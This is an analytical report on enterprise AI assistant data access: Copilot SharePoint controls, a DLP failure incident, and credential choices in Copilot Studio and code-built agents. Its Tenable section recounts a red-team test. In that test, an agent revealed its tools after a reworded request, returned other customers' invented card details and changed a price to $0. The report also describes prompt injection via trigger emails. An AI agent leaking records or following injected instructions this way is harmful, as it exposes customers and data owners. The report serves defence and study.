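CoreView's July press release *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that 66% of enterprises had delayed or cancelled deployments "over concerns AI could expose confidential SharePoint data". CoreView surveyed 279 IT, security and infrastructure decision-makers at organisations that use Microsoft 365, 86% of them in the United States. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and CoreView doesn't say how it recruited the respondents. It also uses the release to advertise its own SharePoint clean-up product.

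"Delayed or cancelled" also groups companies that waited a month with those that gave up. CoreView's release reported that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI was already surfacing sensitive information internally. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, instead gives 73% as the share of delaying organisations that named such exposure as their reason. As CoreView worded it, the figure measures concern among everyone surveyed and doesn't count incidents.

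Other figures suggest rapid adoption. *UK firms face AI data exposure despite Copilot confidence* (Salivio, 2026) reports ShareGate's finding that 94% of UK organisations had deployed Copilot to some degree. In its results for the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft announced more than 30 million paid Copilot licences, which Redmond puts at about 6.75% of its Microsoft 365 customer base. That was twice the 15 million paid seats reported in February in *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026).

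These findings can all be true. A company that bought licences for a tenth of its staff and postponed the rest would count as a deployment in ShareGate's findings and a delay in CoreView's. The low share of the customer base fits partial rollouts, but price and doubts about the product's usefulness could explain it equally well.

### What each control changes

Microsoft advises administrators to tighten sharing settings, make sure every site has a valid owner, clean up unused sites and look for overshared content. This takes a long time in a large company, so Microsoft also offers ways to keep Copilot away from files in the meantime. Copilot licences include many of the SharePoint controls (Microsoft, 2026). Purview, Microsoft's suite for protecting and tracking data, supplies most of the others.

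| Control | Does it change who can open a file? | Effect on Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | No | Limits company-wide search to an approved list of sites |
| Restricted Content Discovery | No | Keeps a chosen site out of search |
| Restricted Access Control | Yes | Closes the site to users outside chosen groups |
| Site access review | Only if the reviewer removes access | Follows the new permissions |
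| Purview data risk assessment | Yes, if an administrator removes a link | Follows the new permissions |
| Sensitivity label | Only if it applies encryption | Gives other rules something to act on |
| Data loss prevention rule for Copilot | No | Stops Copilot from using the content |
| SharePoint Admin Agent | Only if someone acts on its findings | None by itself |

### Hiding sites from search

Restricted SharePoint Search, which Microsoft introduced in 2024, is the bluntest of these. An administrator approves up to 100 sites, and company-wide search and Copilot cover only those. Users can still reach their own files through Copilot, along with files they have recently opened or that colleagues have shared with them directly. Microsoft meant it as a temporary measure for companies that hadn't yet checked their permissions. While the setting is on, a company with several thousand sites loses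 much of what it pays for in Copilot.

Restricted Content Discovery applies to individual sites, so a company can hide a site containing merger plans and leave everything else searchable. When Copilot queries Microsoft's search service, the results leave out files from the protected site, so Copilot can't use them. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) describes it as one of the most important controls for a Copilot deployment.

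For about two years, the control did not stop a file on a protected site from appearing in search and Copilot for anyone who had recently viewed, edited or shared it. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it would close this gap by the end of the month and remove the Copilot buttons from protected sites. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros calls the gap a corner case. It mattered little for people who didn't use the site, but more for those who worked with the sensitive files every day. If one of them had asked Copilot to draft something for a much wider audience, Copilot could have drawn on a merger plan.

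Neither control changes N. Anyone with permission can still open a hidden file from a link or by browsing to it, and so can someone who steals that person's account. Hiding a site also removes it from ordinary company-wide search for the people who need it. Microsoft's *Site admin control for restricted content discovery* describes an option to let the administrators of individual sites turn the setting on or off if they give a justification. They know their content better than a central IT department does, but they may also find the restriction annoying.

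### Closing the files

With Restricted Access Control, a user can access an item only if they have permission for it and also belong to one of the groups the administrator has chosen for the site. Microsoft says this can mitigate oversharing instantly. That claim is fair, because an administrator can block everyone outside those groups without first removing thousands of old links and memberships.

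However, this limit did not fully apply to search results until July 2026, when Microsoft (2026) extended it to searches in SharePoint, across the organisation and in the Office apps. Users now see results only for content that the limit lets them open. The earlier gap may explain Claude Enterprise's leak in Microsoft's comparison of assistants.

Site access reviews tackle the permissions themselves. An administrator picks sites that look overshared and asks their owners to remove anyone who shouldn't have access. This leaves the decision to someone who understands the content, but it only works if the site has such an owner and they have time. In CoreView's survey, 63% of organisations deferred or limited user access reviews because they took too long, and 46% struggled to get employees to complete them. CoreView sells an alternative to manual reviews, but the result is plausible, since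 owners can finish in a minute and avoid complaints by approving everyone on the list.

Microsoft's *Purview DSPM’s Data Risk Assessments now support item-level investigation and remediation* (2026) describes a more direct tool for central administrators. The tool lists overshared items and lets an administrator remove the sharing links, notify the owners or apply labels. The administrator can remove a link without waiting for the owner, but this may cut off someone who was using it for a good reason, and the administrator often can't tell.

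Microsoft made its SharePoint Admin Agent generally available at its Ignite conference in November 2026. An administrator can type "Find overshared sites in my tenant" and get a prioritized list (Microsoft, 2026). Other prompts find inactive sites and sites without owners, which the administrator can then archive or send for review. This should save many hours of reading reports, but the list doesn't change any permissions, and someone still has to decide whether everyone who can open a folder needs access to it.

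### Labels and blocking rules

Sensitivity labels change permissions only when they apply encryption. A label without encryption doesn't stop Ana from opening the salary spreadsheet, though a DLP rule can use the label to stop Copilot from using the file.

The main weakness of rules that depend on labels is that most files have none. Varonis found labelled files in only one organisation in ten. Cyera reports that 97% of sensitive data had no label, that 83% of existing labels were wrong or too low, and that around 40% of the file types companies use can't carry one. These are again vendors' figures, but if they are roughly right, such rules miss most of the data they should cover.

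Automatic labelling helps, but Microsoft Purview can label at most 500,000 SharePoint and OneDrive files per organisation per day (Hoitingh, 2026, *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview*). At that rate, a company would need 200 days to label 100 million files. Most companies won't need to label nearly that many, and the harder part is probably choosing rules that recognise sensitive files without also labelling harmless ones.

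DLP rules for Copilot have gradually widened. By November 2026, according to Hoitingh, they could do the following in Copilot, Copilot Chat and Cowork:

- stop the assistant from using labelled files and emails;
- stop it from answering prompts that contain sensitive data;
- stop it from sending such prompts to a web search.

Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* describes extending this blocking to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever the user keeps them, including on the device. When a rule blocks a document, Copilot tells the user that company policy kept some relevant content out of the answer. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) describes a change that lets a company link this message to its own guidance. This is useful because a user who doesn't understand why an answer is incomplete may look for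 a way round the rule.

Hoitingh lists files that users upload directly into a prompt as a known gap, because DLP doesn't scan them. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft also plans a rule to keep unlabeled sensitive content out of Cowork's answers, with release estimated for January 2027. The rule would only cover content that Purview had already classified as sensitive. Hoitingh advises treating dates on Microsoft's roadmap as planning signals, not commitments.

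### Incident CW1226324

Early in 2026 one of these rules stopped working for some email. Companies had told Copilot not to use messages with a confidential label, and Copilot Chat summarised them anyway when they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Other folders do not appear to have had the problem. Microsoft tracked the incident as CW1226324, and accounts in the trade press give this sequence:

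- On 21 January, customers first reported the behaviour, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros.
- On 3 February, Microsoft issued a service alert. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft identified a "code issue" and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the incident.
- On 10 February, Microsoft gave 21 January as the start date and said that the fix was still rolling out.
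- Around 18 February, the news site BleepingComputer brought the incident to wider attention. Microsoft said that it was contacting a subset of affected users.
- On 19 February, Microsoft told customers that it expected to finish by its next scheduled update, due on 24 February.
- On 20 February, the fix had reached most of the affected environments, as TechInformed (2026) found from public copies of Microsoft's notices.

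The fix started quickly, but there were delays between the first reports and the alert, and again while the update spread. Some customers were still waiting for the update 30 days after the first report. The first alert also did little to convey how serious the problem was. It referred to Copilot Chat "improperly summarizing email messages" and didn't mention that a data protection rule had failed.

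Microsoft later told The Stack that it had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers. It said that users had written the affected messages themselves and stored them in Outlook's desktop version, and that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This fits the cause Microsoft gave. Permission trimming still worked, so Ana could get a summary of her own confidential email but not of Ben's. England's National Health Service, whose support site carried the notice, told the BBC, in an account republished by Ada Derana, that the contents stayed with the people who had written the emails and that no patient information had been exposed.

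In the notation of the previous section, effective access should have been U ∩ S ∩ L, where L is the extra limits on the assistant. For these two folders, part of L stopped working, so Copilot's access widened towards U ∩ S. Microsoft also said in its statement that its "data protection policies remained intact". The customers' settings may well have survived, but the rule did not do what they had set it up to do.

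A company may have good reasons for such a rule even when the user wrote the email. It may have promised a client that no AI system would process certain messages, or worry that a summary will end up in a document for other readers. Better permissions would not have helped, because a company can take Ana's name off the salary folder but can't sensibly take away her access to her own sent mail. The extra limit was the only protection available in this case.

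The public notices don't give the date the defect entered the software, the number of organisations it affected or the number of emails Copilot processed. The defect may have arrived in a faulty update on 21 January, or that may only be the date of the first complaint. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether data had left any organisation or crossed boundaries inside one. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros called for a post-incident report explaining whether the fault had always existed, but Microsoft does not appear to have published one.

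Customers can check the rule themselves. The Microsoft 365 for IT Pros article describes sending a message with a confidential label about a fictitious "Project Bunny", then asking Copilot Chat what it knew about the project. The fix had arrived by then, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. Sent messages normally leave a copy in Sent Items, so the same test before the fix would probably have revealed the fault in a few minutes.

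## From 2024: agents that run on their maker's credentials

Microsoft 365 Copilot leaves out files that its user can't open. An agent that an employee builds may include such files, because it can use the employee's access for everyone who talks to it. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code builder, the agent's maker sets whose access the agent uses for each tool.

### Building and sharing an agent

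Copilot Studio grew out of an older chatbot builder called Power Virtual Agents. A maker doesn't need to write code, and the work goes roughly like this:

1. The maker writes instructions in ordinary language, such as "help staff with questions about their leave".
2. The maker adds knowledge, meaning sources that the agent searches for answers.
3. The maker adds tools, which let the agent look up a record, create a database row or post in Teams. Many tools use connectors, which are ready-made links to other services.
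4. The maker chooses how people sign in to the agent. They use a Microsoft account by default, but a maker who selects "No authentication" opens the agent to anyone with the link.
5. The maker publishes the agent and shares it.

According to Microsoft's *Share agents with other users*, a maker can share an agent with individuals, a security group or everyone in the organisation. Administrators can set sharing limits for an environment, a container that holds apps and agents under common rules. They can, for example, limit the number of people who may chat with each agent. Microsoft says the limits don't remove anyone who already has access and apply only to agents that require sign-in. They therefore don't cover an agent that is open to anyone with the link.

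### Whose account a tool uses

Signing in to an agent shows the agent who is talking to it. It doesn't determine which account a tool uses in another system.

With end-user credentials, the agent prompts the user to log in to the other system, unless she already has a session it can use. The tool then runs under her account, so it can do only what she has permission to do. With maker credentials, the tool runs under the maker's account no matter who is using the agent.

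Suppose that Ben, who built the finance department's agent in the earlier example, also administers the company's personnel database. He can read all 3,000 employee records in it, while Ana can read only her own. Ben builds an agent that tells people how much leave they have left, gives it a tool for looking up employee records, and shares it with Ana's department.

| | End-user credentials | Maker credentials |
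|---|---|---|
| Account the database sees | Ana's | Ben's |
| Effective access | U ∩ S | M ∩ S |
| Records Ana can get through the agent | 1 | 3,000 |
| Name in the database's log | Ana | Ben, whoever asked |
| Does Ana need a database account? | Yes | No |
| Can the tool run with no user present? | No | Yes |

This can go wrong even if Ana is honest. If she is preparing a staffing budget and asks the agent what her colleagues earn, the agent queries the database with Ben's credentials, and the database returns the salaries because Ben is allowed to see them. If Ben has also given the agent a tool for editing records, Ana may be able to change her leave balance.

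The database's log would show that Ben looked up the salaries. To find out who had asked the agent for them, an investigator would have to match the log with the agent's conversation transcripts, which only administrators can read by default. The agent's access also changes with Ben's, so if Ben becomes an administrator of another part of the database, everyone who uses the agent may gain access to that part too.

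Microsoft 365 Copilot would not have given Ana these records, because its search uses her permissions. Microsoft says that agents people build in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app also leave out information from sources the user has no rights to. But Ben's agent can give Ana a salary record even if the personnel department has set every permission correctly. An access review wouldn't catch the problem, because it would list Ben, who should have access, but not Ana.

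### Tenable's travel agent

Ben could instruct the agent to show people only their own records. In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the security company Tenable describes what happened when it tested an agent with a similar instruction, using invented customer data.

The researchers built an agent in Copilot Studio that handled travel bookings without human help. They stored made-up names and credit card details in SharePoint and gave the agent tools to create, look up and update reservations. SecurityBrief UK reports that the agent's instructions required it to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking.

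The agent at first refused to reveal its tools, but listed them all after the researchers reworded the request. The researchers had chosen a lookup tool that returns a single reservation, expecting this to limit each user to one record. When they asked for several reservation numbers, the agent ran the tool once for each number and returned all the records, including the card details, in one message. They also got the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. The update tool was meant to let customers change details such as their dates, but it could also write to the price field.

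Tenable built the agent and doesn't report how many attempts the attacks took, so the test can't show how often such agents fail. Tenable also sells software for securing AI systems. The result is still believable, because the agent's only safeguard against showing one customer another's record was an instruction to the model.

Tenable doesn't say whose credentials the SharePoint tools used. End-user credentials would have protected other customers' bookings if each customer had an account with access only to her own. They probably wouldn't have protected the price, since a customer allowed to edit her reservation could change the price as well as the dates. Tenable recommends restricting an agent's write access to the fields it needs, even if the organisation has to split up its data.

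Ben could apply the same idea to the leave agent. If ordinary code takes the employee number from Ana's sign-in and passes it to the lookup tool, the model never chooses whose record to fetch. The tool could also return only the leave balance, without the salary. Both changes would make it much less harmful to run the agent on Ben's credentials, although the agent would still depend on Ben having written that code correctly.

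### When makers have a good reason

Some makers run an agent on their own credentials because their users have no account in the other system. *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio* (Duffy, 2026) describes an agent connected to ServiceNow, which many companies use to track IT support requests. Duffy's teammates kept getting prompts to sign in to ServiceNow, where they had no accounts and weren't going to get any. Duffy, who had read-only access and thought that was enough, solved the problem by switching the tool to maker credentials.

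This may have been reasonable, depending on why the teammates had no accounts. The company may not have wanted to pay for them, or it may have decided that these people shouldn't see the support requests. Copilot Studio can't distinguish between the two, and the setting lets a maker go ahead without asking whoever is responsible for the data.

A shared identity that doesn't belong to any one person would be safer. Microsoft suggests one for some connections that work for the maker and fail for everyone else. An administrator can give this identity access to only the records the agent needs, and its permissions don't change when the maker gets a new job. But everyone who uses the agent still gets the same access. Let A be what the shared identity may do, and let Vᵢ be what the data's owner would allow user i to do. Then the agent gives nobody too much only if

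A ∩ S ⊆ V₁ ∩ V₂ ∩ … ∩ Vₙ.

In other words, the agent may do only what every one of its users is allowed to do. Adding a user can shrink this shared set of permissions but never enlarge it, so an agent that is safe for five people on a support desk may stop being safe when someone shares it with the whole company.

Microsoft recommends maker credentials for low-risk lookups, such as a weather forecast or the support team's phone number for a postal code. Anyone may have these answers. When only particular people should see the data, Microsoft recommends the user's own sign-in.

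Avoiding sign-in prompts is a weaker reason to use the maker's credentials. Users see a prompt at the start of a conversation, and again when their access expires or someone revokes it, but an agent can often reuse a session from Teams or Microsoft 365. CIAOPS's *What is connecting Copilot agents to Dataverse, Graph, and connectors, really?* (2026), a practitioner's guide, accepts maker credentials for easy demonstrations and calls the user's own "the only sensible default for production". The extra clicks seem a minor inconvenience if they keep 2,999 personnel records closed. A few channels, including mobile apps, don't support user sign-in for tools at all. A maker who needs one of those channels should keep the agent to low-risk data.

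### Agents that start by themselves

The best reason to use maker credentials is that there may be no user to sign in. Microsoft's second release wave of 2024 introduced event triggers, which can start an agent when an email arrives, when someone creates a file, or at a set time.

According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, a trigger can use only the maker's credentials. For the agent to run unattended, every action that requires authentication must use them too. Microsoft has planned to let triggers run on users' own credentials. A notice titled *Microsoft Copilot Studio* announced this feature for 2 June 2025, and Kiser's *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* lists it among the 2026 updates, but Microsoft's overview still describes maker credentials as the only option.

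Makers of unattended agents therefore have little choice about the setting, but they can choose which account's credentials the agent uses. reshmee.netlify.app's *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio* advises treating these credentials like a service account, with minimal privileges and monitoring. An ordinary employee's account has permissions for the employee's whole job. A maker can follow this advice more closely by authorizing the agent's connections with a dedicated account that can do only what the agent needs. Microsoft has also been previewing separate directory identities for agents, which would let administrators set connector permissions for each agent.

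If Ben builds an unattended agent to sort incoming invoices and then lets colleagues chat with it, they may be able to use its tools with Ben's access. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* describes a warning about this that makers see before publishing. It is safer to keep such an agent closed to chat and build a separate one for people's questions.

The other risk is that the event that starts an agent can carry a prompt injection. If an agent starts whenever Ben receives an email, anyone who knows his address may be able to send malicious instructions to an agent with Ben's permissions. Makers can reduce this risk by restricting which events start the agent and what it can do afterwards.

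### Microsoft's list of misconfigurations

In February 2026, Microsoft published a list of ten common mistakes in how organisations set up agents:

- Makers share agents with the whole organisation, or let people use them without signing in.
- Agents send web requests that bypass Microsoft's connectors, or send email to recipients that the model chooses.
- Tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software, stay active without review.
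- Tools run on the maker's credentials, or makers write passwords and keys directly into an agent.
- Nobody removes dormant agents or finds a new owner for those whose owner has left.
- Agents that choose their own steps have no instructions.

Microsoft says it sees these mistakes repeatedly in real organisations but gives no counts. In its example, a support employee connects a help desk agent to a database of customer information and turns off sign-in because the agent is only for colleagues. Microsoft finds more than half of the ten mistakes in this agent. Without sign-in, the agent can't identify the user or use that person's account, so its database tool presumably runs on the maker's credentials or some other shared account. Anyone with the link can then use that account through the agent.

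Microsoft's article is unclear about whether makers get the riskier setting by default. It calls maker authentication the default for "certain tools", then says that tools use end-user credentials by default. Microsoft's documentation for its security scan says that connectors and flows use end-user credentials by default, and that makers get a warning if they switch. The default may have changed recently. In January 2026, Duffy recalled that a few weeks earlier, Copilot Studio had warned that publishing the agent would use Duffy's own credentials, and that this option then seemed to disappear.

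If the default did change, older agents may still use their makers' accounts without anyone having chosen this. Microsoft provides ready-made searches for its Defender security software that find published agents using maker authentication, including dormant ones. An administrator could start with the agents that are shared most widely and whose makers have the most access.

### A block that is off by default

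Makers can still decide which credentials to use after seeing the warning. Administrators can block maker credentials for one environment or a group of environments. The block is off by default, so makers can choose either kind of credentials until an administrator turns it on.

When an administrator turns the block on, all tools in the affected environments switch to end-user credentials, usually within about a minute. Microsoft says this includes existing agents, automated flows that agents use as tools, and stored API keys (secret codes that give software access to a service). People get sign-in prompts the next time they start a conversation. Agents that run on a schedule or respond to events stop working because nobody is there to sign in.

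That side effect is a fair reason to leave the block off in existing environments, where it could break a company's invoice processing without warning. The reason is weaker in new environments, which have no agents to break. A company could turn the block on wherever employees share agents for chat, and keep unattended agents in a separate environment that only a few makers can use. That environment would have to stay outside any group with the block, because a group's setting overrides the settings of the environments in it.

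The block took much longer to arrive than Microsoft first planned. In an early notice, republished by itelio, Microsoft promised a preview in early August 2025 and general availability that fall. The preview came on 3 September, according to Microsoft's release plan. cloudscout.one's *MC1142601* (2025) records a planned general availability date of 19 September, and its *MC1168268* (2025) records a delay to 30 October. In July 2026, Microsoft's roadmap entry *RM566997* (2026) still listed the feature as in development. A later notice, also republished by itelio, gave a date of 25 August 2026, but doesn't confirm that Microsoft met it. By then, organisations had been able to use the preview for almost a year.

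Microsoft has also planned a narrower control that stops people from sharing agents and flows that rely on a maker's credentials. itelio's copy of the notice gives 24 July 2026 for the preview, and Microsoft's *RM566873* (2026) lists general availability for September. Makers could still use their own accounts to build and test an agent, which does little harm while they are its only users. The control would stop Ben from sharing the leave agent with Ana's department.

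## From 2024: agents built in code, where the developer sets the identity

Copilot Studio gives a maker two settings for whose account a tool uses, and shows a warning about the riskier one. A developer who writes an agent in code usually gets neither the settings nor the warning. The agent reaches a file store or a database through ordinary program code, and it acts under whatever credential that code sends.

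### What a framework supplies

Developers often start from an orchestration framework, a library of the parts that agents have in common. The central part is a loop:

1. The framework sends the model the conversation so far and a description of each tool.
2. The model returns either a final answer or the name of a tool with its inputs, such as "read file" and a file number.
3. The framework runs the matching function, which the developer wrote or installed.
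4. The function contacts the file store with some credential and returns the result.
5. The framework adds the result to the conversation and goes back to step 1.

Frameworks also supply memory, which keeps conversations for later, and hand-offs, which transfer a task from one agent to another. They leave step 4 to the developer, because a framework can't determine whether a function should use the company's key or Ana's token. Most of the defaults are for a separate job, controlling who may talk to the agent.

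LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph framework, requires an API key by default for agents on its hosted platform. An agent that a company hosts itself has no authentication until the developer adds it. The API key proves only that the caller has a valid key. If the finance department uses the agent through one web page that holds the key, the agent can't distinguish Ana from the intern.

To tell users apart, the developer writes a handler that checks each request and returns the user's details, which can include their token for another service. LangGraph makes these details available to the agent's functions. In a LangChain example, a function gets the user's GitHub token this way, but the developer still has to write the code that uses it. DataRobot, which documents how to connect LangChain agents to its own tools, warns that LangChain doesn't attach credentials automatically, so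 code must supply them for each incoming request.

An agent's memory needs its own access rules. LangChain's *Custom Authentication and Access Control in LangGraph* lists user sign-in and private conversations as separate tutorials, so a developer could finish one and forget the other. If the agent opens a restricted budget with Ana's token and the text stays in the conversation, anyone who can read that conversation can read the budget without accessing the file store.

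The OpenAI Agents SDK also lets the developer choose which identity an agent uses. In OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the fields for a token and for extra headers are both optional when a developer connects an agent to a tool server. A sample from OpenAI reads one token from an environment variable, a setting that the program loads from the machine it runs on. This is fine for a personal agent, but if a developer deploys the same code for a department, everyone gets the access that the one token allows. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, the developer's own program handles the connection, the approvals and the network boundaries for tool servers that the SDK manages.

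OpenAI's hosted Agents API gives developers more help. According to OpenAI, a developer can supply credentials for a single session or keep reusable ones in a vault. In another OpenAI example, the developer labels a vault with a user's ID, and retrieving the vault doesn't reveal the secret. The developer's code still has to attach the right vault to each session, so a bug that attaches Ben's vault to Ana's session would give her his access. Credentials for tool servers that run locally are more exposed, because other code in the same environment can read them.

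Developers using Microsoft Agent Framework can easily confuse two credentials. According to an answer on a Microsoft forum, the framework's Azure client needs a credential from the developer to connect the program to Azure's agent service. A tool that reads files may need a different one.

Many Azure programs get their credential from DefaultAzureCredential, which tries several identities in turn and stops at the first that yields a token (Microsoft, *DefaultAzureCredential Class*). This may be the developer's own sign-in on a laptop and a managed identity, a service account whose secrets Azure manages, on a server. The same code can therefore act as two different principals, and a test on the laptop mostly shows what the developer is allowed to do. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel framework for Python used to fall back on DefaultAzureCredential for services such as the model connection, according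 to Microsoft's *Azure Authentication Changes in Semantic Kernel Python* (2025).

A hosting platform can also supply an identity. According to Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents*, an agent set up with service accounts runs on either an account the platform provides or one the developer picks. Microsoft Foundry gives every hosted agent its own Entra identity (ankitbko, 2026, *hosted agents part 3*). Either is a better starting point than a key in the code, but a function can still send a key instead of using the platform's identity.

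### One agent built four ways

Suppose Ana's company writes an agent that checks suppliers' invoices. As before, the company stores 2,000,000 files and Ana can open 40,000. The finance library holds 60,000 files, including the 3 she needs, and she can open 30,000 of them. These numbers are invented. The developers could give the agent access in any of these ways:

- **Shared key.** The agent uses one API key that opens the whole file store. Other programs use the same key.
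- **Service account.** The agent signs in as itself, and an administrator has given its account read access to the finance library.
- **Passed token.** The agent forwards the token it received from Ana. The token works for all her files and also for her mail.
- **Exchanged token.** The agent trades Ana's token for a new one that works only at the file store and covers only the finance library.

| | Shared key | Service account | Passed token | Exchanged token |
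|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files in reach when Ana asks | 2,000,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| In reach, but closed to Ana herself | 1,960,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Name in the file store's log | The key's, which several programs share | The agent's | Ana's | Ana's, and the agent's if the token records it |
| What someone who steals the credential gets | The whole file store, until someone replaces the key | The finance library, until someone disables the account or changes its secret | Ana's files and mail, until the token expires | Ana's part of the finance library, until the token expires |
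| Can it run with no user present? | Yes | Yes | Not normally | Not normally |

The shared key is the easiest option to set up but the worst on almost every row. Microsoft warns that when developers write a secret into an agent's code, every copy of the agent contains it, and one leaked log or settings file can expose the whole tenant. Replacing a shared key also interrupts every other program that uses it, which gives people a reason to delay.

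With a service account, the log at least distinguishes the agent's actions from those of other programs. It doesn't show whether Ana or a colleague made the request, so the agent has to keep its own record of who asked for what. Ana's permissions also don't limit what the agent can read for her. As with the shared identity in the previous section, some users get too much access unless everyone is allowed to see everything the account can read.

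Passing Ana's token along looks much better, because she can't use the agent to open anything she couldn't already open. But the token has to work at every service the agent forwards it to, so an attacker who breaks into one of those services can take the token and use it at the others.

The exchanged token avoids this but requires more setup. The agent needs its own credential to make the exchange, and the authorization server has to support the exchange. The figure of 30,000 assumes the supplier offers a scope for one library. If the narrowest scope covers all files, the agent can again reach Ana's 40,000 files, though not her mail.

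The table understates what happens if an attacker takes over the running agent. They don't have to settle for Ana's token, because they can wait for other people to sign in. If 50 people use the agent in that time, the attacker can reach

(U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ U₅₀) ∩ S,

which is everything that any of the 50 may do, within the tokens' scopes. With passed tokens, this could easily come to more than the service account's 60,000 files, especially if the finance director is one of the users. A narrow service account is therefore worse than passed tokens when a curious employee asks the wrong question, but may be better when an outsider controls the agent.

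If exchanged tokens are limited to the finance library, the attacker can use them to get at most 60,000 files. But an attacker who also has the agent's own credential may be able to request tokens for any other service an administrator has let the agent call. Short token lifetimes don't help much against someone who can keep requesting new tokens, so the list of approved services matters a great deal.

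Microsoft offers a way to keep these secrets out of the agent's code. A second container (an isolated package of software) runs beside the agent and handles the exchanges and the tokens. This should prevent many leaks, but a compromised agent can presumably still request tokens from the container.

### Red Hat's intersection of permissions

Red Hat, which sells software for running applications across clouds, uses the terms impersonation and delegation, introduced earlier, for much the same choice. Forwarding the user's token is impersonation. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and receives a limited grant. In Red Hat's demonstration, the agent's effective permissions are the intersection of the user's permissions and its own:

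E = U ∩ G,

where G is what the company allows that agent to reach. An ordinary OAuth scope usually names a kind of action, such as reading files. Here G names parts of the company's data, such as the finance department's documents.

The demonstration has five documents. Four each belong to a single department, and the fifth is public. Red Hat works through the case of a user called Bob, who can open three documents himself but only two through an agent called summarizer-tech. The other results in this table follow from the same rule.

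| User and departments | Opens directly | Through summarizer-tech (finance and engineering) | Through reviewer-general (all departments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: engineering, finance | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bob: finance, admin | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Carol: HR | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The last column is the same as the direct one, because an agent that may reach every department inherits all its user's permissions. The intersection adds protection only if somebody keeps G narrow. Departments are also a coarse unit, so if Bob asks summarizer-tech about one invoice, it can still read every finance document he can read.

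The agents in the demonstration don't carry tokens or check permissions. A separate policy engine computes the intersection of permissions and allows or refuses each request. As with Copilot's permission trimming, nothing the model generates can override this check. The design also lets a company deploy the same summarizer twice, once for HR and once for finance and engineering, by changing only the policy.

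The policy engine rejects any request that isn't made on behalf of a user. This prevents a lot of misuse, but it also blocks agents that start when an email arrives, so a company would need another arrangement for those.

Red Hat's sample delegation tokens name the agent as the subject and the user, Alice, as the actor. Under the token exchange standard, the user is the subject and the software is the actor. Red Hat's engine allows only the permissions shared by everyone named in the token, so the order makes no difference there. Other software that follows the standard could take the token to mean that Alice is acting for the agent.

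### Copying permissions into a search index

Many custom agents answer questions from company documents. An agent can send each search to SharePoint with the user's token, and SharePoint then applies its current permissions. Developers often prefer to copy the text into a separate index, where they can process it beforehand and search it faster. Copying the text doesn't copy SharePoint's permissions, so the developers have to add those to the index too.

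Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026), published in April, describes a project of this kind. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching for relevant passages and giving them to a model along with the question.) The customer wanted briefings for several groups of staff, based on a large number of documents, many of them highly sensitive. Microsoft's engineers built it like this:

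1. An ingestion program reads documents from SharePoint. It uses a permission called Sites.Selected, which opens no site until an administrator approves that site.
2. The program asks Microsoft Graph who may read each file, including people who have access through a folder or site.
3. It stores the text in the index with the ID numbers of those users and groups. It uses ID numbers because email addresses can change.
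4. When someone searches, the application adds a filter that returns a passage only if the person's ID, or the ID of one of their groups, is on the passage's list.

The filter runs before any text leaves the index. Microsoft advises against retrieving everything and removing forbidden passages afterwards, because by then the application already has the data.

The main weakness is that the lists go out of date. If the finance team removes Ana from a file at noon and the ingestion program next runs at midnight, she can still get the file's content from the agent until then. With one run every 24 hours, a withdrawn permission keeps working for up to a day, or about 12 hours on average if changes come at random times. Running the program more often shortens the delay, and SharePoint can send a notification that triggers an update when permissions change. Microsoft's customer accepted a limited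 delay.

Changes to group membership may take effect sooner. The index stores the finance group's ID, not its members, and the filter uses the groups Ana belongs to when she searches. So removing her from the group can work almost at once if the application looks up her current groups. But if the whole group loses access to a file, the change has to wait for the next indexing run.

Microsoft's sample code saves the group IDs as a single string, but the filter expects a list, so the two appear incompatible as printed. The code also records only named users and groups. If Ana can open a file only through a company-wide link, the file probably won't appear in her results, which is safer than showing her files she isn't allowed to open.

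The index is also a second place to protect, because it holds text from every approved site and anyone who can query it without the filter can read all of it. As with the leave agent, ordinary code should take the user's ID from their sign-in, because a prompt injection could make the model supply the finance director's ID instead.

A briefing also needs its own access list, because it combines files with different readers. If one source is open to 200 people and another to 10, only people who can read both should see the briefing. The application can enforce this by setting the briefing's access list to the intersection of the sources' lists.

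### Outside assistants that query live or keep a copy

Companies that connect another supplier's assistant to SharePoint face the same choice. In its comparison of Copilot with three competitors, described earlier, Microsoft distinguishes live connectors, which query SharePoint when the user asks, from synced connectors, which copy content into the other supplier's store. It says that ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise both have synced connectors, and that these apply permissions as they stood at the last synchronisation.

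Microsoft recommends live connectors because SharePoint then checks the current permissions every time. Microsoft competes with these products and has an interest in keeping files inside its own service, but its argument is correct. The argument also applies to a design with the same delay that Microsoft's own engineers had published less than three weeks before the tests.

Some of SharePoint's other controls also apply to a live connector. When Microsoft hid a site with Restricted Content Discovery, none of the three competitors could find a file there that the user hadn't recently worked with, but all three, like Copilot, found one that the user had recently worked with.

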